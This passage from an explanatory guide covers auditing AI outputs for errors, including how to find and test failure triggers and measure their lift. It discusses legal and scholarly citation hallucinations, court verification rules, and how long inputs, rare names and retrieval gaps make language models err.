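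The type of user asking a question may also trigger errors, but the effect depended on the system. Das and colleagues sorted the questions in their main benchmark by the kind of user who might ask them. For the civil code, keyword search with Llama 3 8B made errors on 80% of citizens' questions and 26.2% of legal experts' questions. With GPT-5 in place of Llama, experts' questions had the higher error rate, at 11.7% compared with 2.9% for citizens' questions. An organisation that kept focusing its audits on citizens' questions after this change would be checking the group with fewer errors per question.

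With keyword search and GPT-5, 14 of the 168 answers about the civil code contained an unsupported or wrong claim. Eleven of those 14 contained only one such claim, so reviewers also can't rely on a bad answer looking bad throughout.

### When the right authority is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when none of the available authorities is right, a situation that resembles a retrieval gap. Each of the 5,314 questions shows a passage from a court opinion that cites a case. The model has to choose the case's holding, the legal point the court cited it for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct response was that none of the holdings applied.

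Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. These were low-cost models that mostly ran with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions where none was right, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the questions that included it.

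Disagreement between models was a useful trigger for checking an answer. Demir accepted an answer from the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same option. On 3,720 questions, this reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. Even if reviewers spotted every error, a random check would have to cover about half of the answers to remove as many.

The second model added about 1% to the computing cost, but it also raised the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was available, from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir didn't measure how much time people spent on these questions and had no estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. The right holding was missing from 31% of the questions by design, so these rates can't predict how often a tool will fail in ordinary use.

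### Invented cases and misstated cases

AI-written legal documents sometimes cite cases that don't exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. A citation failed if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations failed with early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% with the best model from 2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check.

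Checking whether a case exists is easy to automate. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the tools of Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records. Its software can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flag the ones it can't find. The article pairs each of four kinds of mistake with the check that catches it.

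| Mistake | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | The case doesn't exist | A free citation lookup |
| Misstated case | The case is real but doesn't support the point | Careful reading of the case |
| Bad law | A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| Weak argument | The brief gives up a point that the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

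Only the lookup can cover everything at almost no cost in reviewers' time. It has to compare names as well as numbers, because an invented case can carry a real reference. Liu and colleagues give the example of "995 F.2d 348", which a citation attached to a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The reference is real, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The errors that remain after the lookup take longer to find. A program can flag a fake citation in a second, but a lawyer may need half an hour to read a case that was misstated, so the number of errors found per citation checked is a poor measure here.

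AI can help with the reading, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and combined them with AI-written summaries of cases. Using legal databases, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall, including 83.2% of the misstated holdings and 95.2% of the altered quotations, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Judging from its overall score, about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Each excerpt took 15.3 steps on average, and a person would still have to resolve every flag.

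### Counts of caught cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court matters involving AI-fabricated or misused material. On October 19, 2026, it listed 2,203 matters, according to Demir. In 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. Checking only that the authority existed would not have caught that mistake. Hicks reports that more than 800 of the matters involved licensed lawyers, though most involved people representing themselves.

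The database can't supply a base rate. It lists only errors that a court or an opponent caught, and nobody knows how many filings used AI. It probably underrepresents misstated cases, because they are harder to notice than cases that don't exist.

Even the trend is unclear. Demir reports that 1,264 of the matters date from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin found a decrease this year and credits greater awareness and better models. Both could be right if the monthly number peaked early in the year. Neither report shows whether AI-assisted filings have become more accurate, because the count also depends on how many people use AI and how closely courts check filings.

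### Why courts want every citation checked

On November 20, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit published a rule for filings prepared with AI. Henderson reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. If they don't comply, the court can strike the document, treat the affected argument as abandoned, or dismiss the appeal. It can also fine them or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees. According to the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules* page, its rule changes take effect on January 1, 2027.

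A random spot-check can't meet this standard. If one of a brief's 20 citations is invented, a lawyer who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. A targeted audit might raise that chance, but the lawyer would still be vouching for citations that nobody had read. Even if each citation has only a 6.57% chance of being fake, independently of the others, a brief with 20 has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake.

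Courts already hold lawyers responsible for checking what they file. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit considered a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The cases it cited were real, but the brief contained false quotations and misleading arguments. LLRX reports that the court said lawyers must "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation they present to this Court". In another case, the federal district court in Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority had broken the rules, even though they had shared the work.

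Some lawyers therefore see no need for a special rule. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the Fifth Circuit abandoned a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that the duty already existed but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted filings that did not comply with it. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut courts have a similar requirement, which also covers AI-produced evidence.

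Courts accept less than perfect recall in document review. Cormack and Grossman explain that federal rules require a reasonable search and limit searches whose burden outweighs their likely benefit. A party that misses some relevant emails after a careful search may have done enough. A brief, by contrast, has few enough citations that someone can read them all, and the lawyer has personally told the court that each one is sound.

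An organisation with a fixed review budget must complete these checks first. Suppose that 200 of the running example's 10,000 answers end up in court filings and that each takes 15 minutes to check in full, using 50 of the 100 hours. If the remaining answers have the same error rates as before, a targeted audit finds about 43 errors in the other 50 hours, and a random spot-check finds 20. The targeted audit's advantage shrinks as filings take up more of the budget, because setting up the trigger still takes 10 hours. Once more than 336 answers go into filings, fewer than 16 hours remain, and the random spot-check finds more errors.

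## Finding failure triggers and testing whether they are real

The running example has taken its trigger for granted. A real organisation has to find one and test whether it works. This takes five steps:

1. Collect errors that reviewers have confirmed.
2. Describe each error in free text.
3. Group the descriptions by suspected cause.
4. Turn each cause into a condition that a person or program can detect before anyone reviews the output.
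5. Measure the condition's lift on outputs that played no part in suggesting it.

### Symptoms and mechanisms

Suppose reviewers of the legal research assistant confirm that several answers give wrong filing deadlines. The wrong deadline is a symptom, and the mechanism behind it can differ between answers. The records of one answer show that the search step fetched an outdated court rule, and the model accurately repeated the old deadline. In another answer, the model had the current rule but miscounted the days.

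The difference matters in step 4. Nobody can tell before review that a date is wrong, so the closest detectable condition to the symptom is that the answer contains a date. If 5,000 of the month's 10,000 answers contain one and 250 of those are wrong, the lift is only 1.25, below the running example's break-even of 1.67. A narrower condition, based on the mechanism, is that a later version of the fetched document exists. If a program marks 600 such answers and 120 are wrong, the lift is 5.

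Reviewers can check a suspected cause by changing it and nothing else. Here, they would give the model the current rule and ask the same question several times. If the model now nearly always gives the right deadline, the old rule probably caused the errors.

One symptom can have many causes. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 961 failures of AI agents into eight broad categories, then regrouped them by cause. The 264 failures in the "incomplete" category were spread over 163 groups. Some agents planned an action but never took it, while others finished a calculation but stopped before saving the file. The exact number of groups means little, because removing one requirement for similarity within a group reduced the total from 505 to 23.

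Their format for describing a failure is also useful for manual work. It records the wrong or missing action, where in the task it happened, the condition under which it arose, and what would have corrected it.

### Error analysis by hand

*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a manual way to do the first three steps, called *error analysis*. Someone who knows the subject reads records of real use and notes anything wrong. In a long exchange, noting the first failure is usually enough, because later ones may follow from it. That person then sorts the notes into categories and counts them.

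Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend that a person read at least 30 records before using a language model, because the model's early suggestions could bias the person's judgment. The model can then search for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each one. They advise reading at least 100 records and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure.

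In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) describes Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment industry. Its team took notes on dozens of conversations and found that three kinds of issue made up over 60% of the problems. The assistant failed 66% of the time when users gave dates in phrases such as "two weeks from now". A program can find such phrases before anyone reads the conversation, so they could serve as a trigger. The trigger's lift would be 66% divided by the assistant's overall error rate.

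The hamel.dev guide *AI Evals* advises reviewers to record problems first and look for causes later, because they then write better notes and read more records. The resulting categories may therefore describe symptoms, so someone still has to look for the mechanisms. The guide also warns that reviewers' idea of a good answer changes as they read. That is useful during exploration, but reviewers need a fixed standard before measuring lift, or they may judge some outputs more strictly than others.

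The suggested numbers of records suit systems that fail often. In the running example, 30 randomly chosen answers would contain 1.2 errors on average and have a 29% chance of containing none. A month of random spot-checks, which covers 1,000 answers and yields about 40 errors, is a better starting point. Even 100 random answers have a 37% chance of missing a kind of failure that affects 1% of outputs, so a run of answers with no new kinds of failure doesn't prove that none remain.

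### From a cause to a detectable condition

Software engineering has a good example of step 4. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. It took a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they stopped all or most users from using the system normally.

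In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error but handled it incorrectly. Only 25% of the other failures involved incorrect error handling.

Faulty error handling is a mechanism, and engineers had diagnosed it after the damage was done. Yuan and colleagues looked for signs of it that anyone could see in the code beforehand, and found three:

- the error-handling code does nothing, or only records the error in a log;
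- it shuts down the whole system in response to too broad a class of errors;
- it contains a programmer's reminder such as "TODO" or "FIXME".

These patterns caused 35% of the catastrophic failures. The researchers then wrote Aspirator, a program that searches for them and takes less than 15 seconds per system. They ran it on nine systems with 36,745 blocks of error-handling code, and it produced 615 warnings. They judged 121 to be bugs, 379 to be bad practice with unclear consequences, and 115 to be false alarms. They reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

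Yuan and colleagues also calculate that Aspirator could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four systems it can read. That figure is probably too favorable, because the patterns Aspirator looks for came from those same failures. The run on nine systems is a fairer test, although four of the nine had also supplied failures for the original study. Calculating lift from that run would require also checking some of the blocks that had no warning. Yuan and colleagues counted the warnings but not the hours people spent reading them.

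The 92% figure is the share of catastrophic failures that involved faulty error handling, not the chance that faulty error handling leads to catastrophe. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out the many errors that the software handled correctly. Of the 198 failures in the sample, all of them already severe, about 82 involved faulty handling. Of those 82, 44 were catastrophic, or 54%, which is about 2.2 times the 24% rate for the whole sample.

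### Automatic discovery

*ProbeLLM* describes a system that searches for a language model's weaknesses and groups them. It works in five steps:

1. It starts with questions from an existing test.
2. It either moves to a topic it has barely covered or writes a variation on an earlier question. To choose which question to follow up, it computes f/n + β√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of follow-ups the question has had, f is how many of those the model got wrong, N is the number of follow-ups to the question it came from, and β sets the bonus for neglected questions.
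3. A second language model, equipped with web search and a programming tool, writes the new question and works out the right answer.
4. For each failure, a language model describes what was wrong with the answer. A program then groups failures that are similar in both question and description, so that the groups don't simply reflect topics.
5. A language model writes a summary of each group. It sees typical failures, along with borderline ones paired with similar questions that the tested model got right. The pairs help it work out where the weakness ends.

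The researchers tried this on 12 models with 100 questions from each of five starting tests, and the models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B failed 71% to 90% of the time with this method, compared with 38% to 67% with AutoDetect, an earlier automatic method. Llama's failures formed 19 groups, whereas its failures on the existing tests formed only four. Human judges found the reference answer correct for about 94% of the questions they checked, and rated the faithfulness of the group summaries at about 4.3 out of 5.

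However, between 32% and 51% of the failures belonged to no group in the five models for which the researchers report this figure. The error rates also aren't lifts, because the system writes questions to provoke failures instead of sampling ordinary use.

Clustering algorithms can find groups even when failures have no common cause. *FailureScope* (2026) checks for this in 25 groups of tasks that the same models tended to fail. The groups were only loosely separated, scoring 0.119 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a comparison with shuffled data showed that the models' individual failure rates alone could not have produced even that much separation.

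*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic methods could rediscover known weaknesses, using mathematics problems labelled by skill and exam questions labelled by subject. A label counted as a known weakness if the tested model got at least a third of its questions wrong. The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the questions the tested model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Its descriptions scored between 2.9 and 4.5 out of 5 for how well they matched the known weaknesses, depending on the model and questions. A method that grouped embeddings never scored above 3.25. The scores don't penalise false patterns, so the patterns either method finds are only candidates.

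*ProbeAgent* goes further by testing its explanations. For each suspected cause, it builds new tasks that keep the cause but change the setting, and runs the same agent on them. An explanation passes if there are at least three new tasks and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them.

| Result for 119 suspected causes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error never recurred | 48 | 40.3% |
| Error recurred, but too seldom to pass | 26 | 21.8% |
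| Passed | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three new tasks tested | 25 | 21.0% |

Most plausible explanations failed or remained unproven, but an auditor can accept weaker triggers. A condition that causes an error in 30% of tasks has about a 22% chance of passing a test on three new tasks, and a 34% chance of producing no errors in them. Yet in a system with a base rate of 4%, that condition would have a lift of 7.5, meaning errors are 7.5 times as frequent as the base rate.

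### Testing one candidate on 100 outputs

To measure lift, reviewers first fix the exact wording of the condition. They then draw 50 outputs at random from those that meet it and 50 from those that don't, mix them together, and check them without knowing which are which. Suppose they get this result:

| | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 50 | 50 |
| Confirmed errors | 8 | 1 |
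| Error rate | 16% | 2% |
| 95% interval for the error rate | 8.3% to 28.5% | 0.4% to 10.5% |

The difference is 14 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which works reasonably well with small counts, combines the two intervals. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, l₁ and l₂ the lower ends of their intervals, and u₁ and u₂ the upper ends, the limits for the difference are:

lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

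upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The resulting interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. It excludes zero, so the trigger probably predicts errors. If it didn't, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

The lift is the 16% error rate among answers with the trigger divided by the base rate for all outputs. Because 15% of the month's answers have the trigger, the base rate is 0.15 × 16% + 0.85 × 2%, or 4.1%, and the lift is 3.9. Dividing by 2% would overstate the lift because that rate covers only answers without the trigger, while dividing by the sample's 9% error rate would understate it because half the sample has the trigger. The interval for the lift runs from about 1.2 to 6, so the test alone doesn't establish that the lift exceeds the break-even of 1.67.

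Much of that uncertainty comes from having only one error in the group without the trigger. If earlier random spot-checks have shown that the base rate is close to 4%, reviewers can rely on the marked answers alone. The interval for the marked answers' error rate has a low end of 8.3%, which is still above the 6.7% at which the targeted audit breaks even.

At 9 minutes per marked answer and 6 per unmarked one, the test takes 12.5 hours. Checking the marked answers takes 7.5 of those hours, and a targeted audit might have covered them anyway.

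### Why reported errors mislead

Many organisations already have a file of complaints, but finding triggers in it requires knowing how common each feature is among all answers. If 60% of the complaints concern long answers and 60% of all answers are long, length has a lift of 1, meaning that long answers draw complaints at the same rate as other answers.

Stringham and colleagues therefore judge a pattern by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of all errors that fit the pattern, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs that fit it divided by the number of correct ones that do. A category as broad as "complex problem solving" could have high coverage simply because it includes many outputs. In the running example, the trigger has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 240 to 1,260, or 0.19.

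Dividing coverage by the share of all outputs with the trigger also gives the lift. If coverage is 60% and 15% of outputs have the trigger, the lift is 4. Nobody has to review correct outputs for this calculation, because a program can count the outputs with the trigger. However, it works only if the collected errors are representative, and errors collected from complaints rarely are.

Suppose a worthless trigger marks 1,500 answers, 60 of which are wrong, while 340 of the other 8,500 are wrong. If users report 20% of the errors in marked answers but only 5% of the rest, the file will contain 12 marked errors and 17 others. The shortcut then gives the trigger a lift of about 2.8, although its true lift is 1. This could easily happen if the trigger selects answers with dates, which users can check against a calendar.

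Husain and Shankar (2025) note in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that a program trained to flag likely failures favors the kinds it can already detect. Errors from past targeted audits have the same bias. These collections can suggest triggers, but reviewers should measure lift on a fresh random sample.

### Testing many candidates

A trigger also looks stronger than it is when reviewers test it on the data that suggested it. Suppose reviewers search a random spot-check of 1,000 answers for features that the errors share. They consider 20 features that have nothing to do with errors, such as the day of the week, and each applies to 50 answers. On average, each group of 50 contains two errors, but the worst of the 20 groups will typically contain five, an apparent lift of 2.5. If reviewers test that group's feature on the same 1,000 answers, they will find the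 same five errors. In next month's answers, the feature's expected lift is 1.

Fresh data removes this bias, but some worthless candidates will still pass by luck if reviewers test enough of them. Suppose a candidate passes when at least 5 of its 50 marked answers are wrong, the base rate is 4%, and the candidates are unrelated.

| Worthless candidates tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
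| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 14 | 50% |
| 20 | 63% |

Reviewers could demand stronger evidence. If they require eight errors in 50, the chance that at least one of 20 worthless candidates passes falls below 2%. But they would also reject a trigger as good as the one in the running example 44% of the time.

Retesting the successful candidates usually works better. If a candidate must produce at least five errors in each of two separate samples of 50, the chance that any of 20 worthless candidates passes both is about 5%, while a trigger with a true error rate of 16% passes both 84% of the time.

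Testing 20 candidate triggers on 50 marked answers each would take 150 hours, more than the whole monthly budget, but the random spot-checks can replace much of this testing. Reviewers can draw candidates from the errors in one month's spot-check and first test them on the next month's 1,000 answers. This requires no extra reading, because a trigger that applies to 5% of answers will already appear in about 50 of them. Only the candidates that pass need a new sample, which takes about 7.5 hours each.

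Some conditions, such as a question that assumes something false, require judgment to detect. If a language model detects them, reviewers have to test the model as well. For automated judges, Husain and Shankar recommend having an expert label 100 to 200 examples and reserving 40% to 45% of them for a single final test. Reviewers who adjust the model's instructions after seeing the results of that test need new examples, because the old ones have helped shape the trigger.

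## How four common triggers produce errors in language models

An organisation can start its search for triggers with four conditions that researchers have studied and that make language models err: very long inputs, rarely mentioned names, citations and retrieval gaps. Knowing the mechanism behind each helps reviewers define a narrow trigger and choose a suitable check, although they still have to measure the trigger's lift in their own outputs. The studies below count errors per answer or per reference, not per hour of review.

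### Long inputs

A model receives its instructions, the fetched documents and the user's question as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Before adding each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence. The weights add up to 1, so an irrelevant passage that resembles the question takes weight away from the passage that answers it.

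Researchers call such passages *distractors*. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) models the harm done by the strongest distractor in the input, and a longer input is likely to contain a stronger one. Suppose each irrelevant passage independently has a 0.5% chance of matching the question better than the right passage does. The chance that at least one of them does is 5% with 10 irrelevant passages and 39% with 100.

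In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known study of long inputs, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models of the time often failed to use a fact placed in the middle of a long input. Later work has shown that position is only part of the problem. In the tests described in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), accuracy fell as the input grew even though the needed facts always came at the end, directly before the question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 generally lost less accuracy than open models, but their losses were still substantial on most tasks.

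Those three models are well out of date. Comparable figures for the models of late 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear how large the effect is now, or whether it still exists.

Work from 2026 has focused on distractors. According to *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a small share of passages that are on topic but misleading is enough to reduce accuracy severely. The loss is not proportional to their number, so filtering out some of them may recover little. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Accuracy fell when long distractors stood between the question and the answer, and unrelated chat history in that position reduced it most. The study recommends putting the question last.

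Longer inputs may also bring little new information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, cut the retrieved documents for three sets of questions to 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions that the documents could answer, but raising it again to 10,000 hardly changed that share.

A program can detect this trigger from the system's records by counting the tokens in each input. It can also flag inputs in which two passages from different documents closely resemble each other, such as the current and former versions of a statute. This second condition is narrower and closer to the mechanism that produces the error.

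The first check can also be automatic. A program reruns the question with only the passages that the answer relied on, placed just before the question, and sends the output to a reviewer if the answer changes. If the model relied on the wrong passage the first time, this check will probably miss the error, because the shorter input contains the same passage. To catch that error, a reviewer has to search the original input for a competing passage.

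### Rarely mentioned names

Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays connects the error rate to a quantity that someone could count in the training text. It has four steps:

1. Take all the statements of birthdays in the training text and find the share that concern people whose birthday appears only once. This is the *singleton rate*.
2. Apply an estimate that Alan Turing devised, by which the share of a sample made up of things seen once is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new. If the singleton rate is 20%, about 20% of further birthday statements of the same kind will concern people whose birthday the training text never gave.
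3. For those people, the model has no reason to prefer one date to another, so any date it gives will be wrong 364 times out of 365.
4. The first stage of training teaches the model to imitate the text. If the text usually states a birthday instead of admitting ignorance, the model will too.

This is where the 20% minimum mentioned earlier comes from. More exactly, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

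error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the text, and is usually small after the first stage of training. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples but only 7.7% with one million. The simple rule, that the error rate is at least the singleton rate, is therefore an approximation for very large amounts of text.

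The number of facts seen once indicates how many facts are missing from the training data, but the model doesn't necessarily get the facts it saw once wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a program could come close to the minimum error rate by memorising everything it saw. Real models also forget some of what they have seen, though they seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which many texts repeat.

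Errors of this kind aren't inevitable in a finished product, because a second stage of training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer while giving one point for a right one. Guessing would then raise the model's expected score only if it was more than 90% confident.

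Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partly right or refused to answer. On November 1, 2026, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 14% for Command A+.

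A low rate doesn't mean a model knows more. The test also produces a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures imply the following results for two leading models.

| Share of all questions | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) |
|---|---|---|
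| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Refused or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about 24% of its clearly right or wrong answers were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini. Changing models could therefore change an organisation's base rate of errors more than any audit would. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which led on accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

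These figures show what models do when they don't know a fact. They don't compare rare names with common ones, so they don't show the lift for this trigger. The evidence that obscurity matters comes from older work, such as the 2024 finding that models made more mistakes about obscure court cases than prominent ones.

A program can detect the trigger by extracting the names in each question and counting how often they appear in a large collection of text, such as an encyclopedia. The count only approximates how often a name appeared in the training data, which developers rarely reveal. Reviewers can narrow the trigger to answers that give a fact that can't be inferred from a pattern, such as a date, an amount or a middle name.

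A program can also ask the same question several times in separate sessions. When the model is guessing, the answers will often differ, as the three answers about Kalai's birthday did. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, because a model can consistently repeat a mistake from its training text. The right check for this trigger is to look up the fact in an authoritative record, without judging whether it sounds plausible. This is often quick, so t′ may be lower than for an ordinary check.

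### Citations

A reference follows a regular format of surnames and initials, a title, a journal and a year. A model sees this format millions of times in training and learns to reproduce it as reliably as spelling. The combination of names, title and year follows no pattern, so the model has to recall it. When recall fails, the model can still produce a correctly formatted reference with the wrong details.

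Invented titles are nevertheless harder to excuse than invented birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the singleton argument, points out that few article titles are likely to appear only once in the training text, so its theory gives no statistical reason why a model must invent titles.

Citation errors fall into three types, and a database lookup is useful for only two of them.

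| Type of error | What a lookup shows | Recent measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | No work has this title | 35.3% of responses from five models released in 2026 |
| Real work, wrong details | The work exists, but its authors, journal, year or identifier differ | Author list wrong in about 48% of references to real works with a working identifier |
| Real work that doesn't support the claim | Nothing wrong | No comparable recent rate |

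The first two measurements come from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. A program looked up every title in four databases, and people reviewed the possible matches. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were invented references and 14.9% were correct in every detail the researchers checked.

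Individual models differed widely. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. The test may have been harder than ordinary use, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was a published fabrication, so there was no real source to recall.

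When a reference contains a wrong detail, it is usually in the author list. Among references to real works with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the model got the first author right and invented the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but it got the author list right in only 28.7% of them, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6. A reviewer who checks only the title and first author would miss most of these errors.

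Evidence on the third type is much thinner. Topaz and colleagues didn't test whether the papers supported the passages, which would have required experts to read them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites ALCE, a test in which even the best systems from 2023 provided complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the other two types of error also persist when models can search the web.

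#### Whether the requested format matters

Asking for a different citation style doesn't seem to make a model's references more accurate. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models produce about 108,000 references on computer science topics in eight styles, including APA, Chicago and IEEE. For each detail, such as the title or year, the error rates of any two styles differed by less than four percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

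The effect of asking for an identifier appears to be untested. The nine models had to supply a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for a publication), and Topaz and colleagues asked for either a DOI or the paper's number in PubMed, a medical database. Neither study included a comparison without an identifier.

All nine models got a smaller share of the titles right when they had to supply 15 references instead of 5. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the share fell from 55.2% to 34.4%. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply. A long list is therefore a possible trigger, and a program can detect it by counting the references. However, these were small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

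#### Invented references in published research

Two large studies have looked for invented references in scholarly writing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against databases of known works. Typing errors and missing records had always left some references unmatched, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models became common.

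By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

The other study, an audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, identified invented references individually. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 invented references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The share of papers containing an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

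Both studies found a steep rise, but Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the audit found in more than three years. Part of the gap comes from method. The audit flagged references whose identifiers led to unrelated papers, so it may have missed invented references with no identifier. Zhao and colleagues used the excess of failed matches, which can't show that any particular reference is invented and would include any other cause of failed matches that grew after 2022.

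Smaller counts also show invented references increasing. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

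Invented references are also thinly spread. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched. Checking a few references at random will usually miss the invented ones, as with the legal brief described earlier. Ordinary review also misses most of them. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still there when journals published the papers.

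As with legal citations, an automatic lookup should cover every reference, and here it should compare all the authors as well as the title and identifier. A person still needs to confirm each failed match. After two rounds of automatic matching, Zhao and colleagues could not match 1.54% of references, and most of those were probably real works that the databases lacked or the program had misread. The reading time the lookup saves is best spent on the third type of error.

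### Retrieval gaps

When the fetched documents lack the answer, a model can say so, answer from memory or make something up from the documents. To study this, researchers need a way to recognise a gap without knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues call context *sufficient* if someone could use it to construct a plausible answer to the question.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only document says that Ali lives in Paris. The context is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. If the document also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer in the documents to be true.

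A language model can apply this definition quite well. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels for 93% of 115 questions paired with documents. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort larger sets of questions. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer, but they were still right 35% to 62% of the time, from memory or by luck. The models also made mistakes when the context was sufficient, so fixing the search step wouldn't remove every error.

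#### What newer models do

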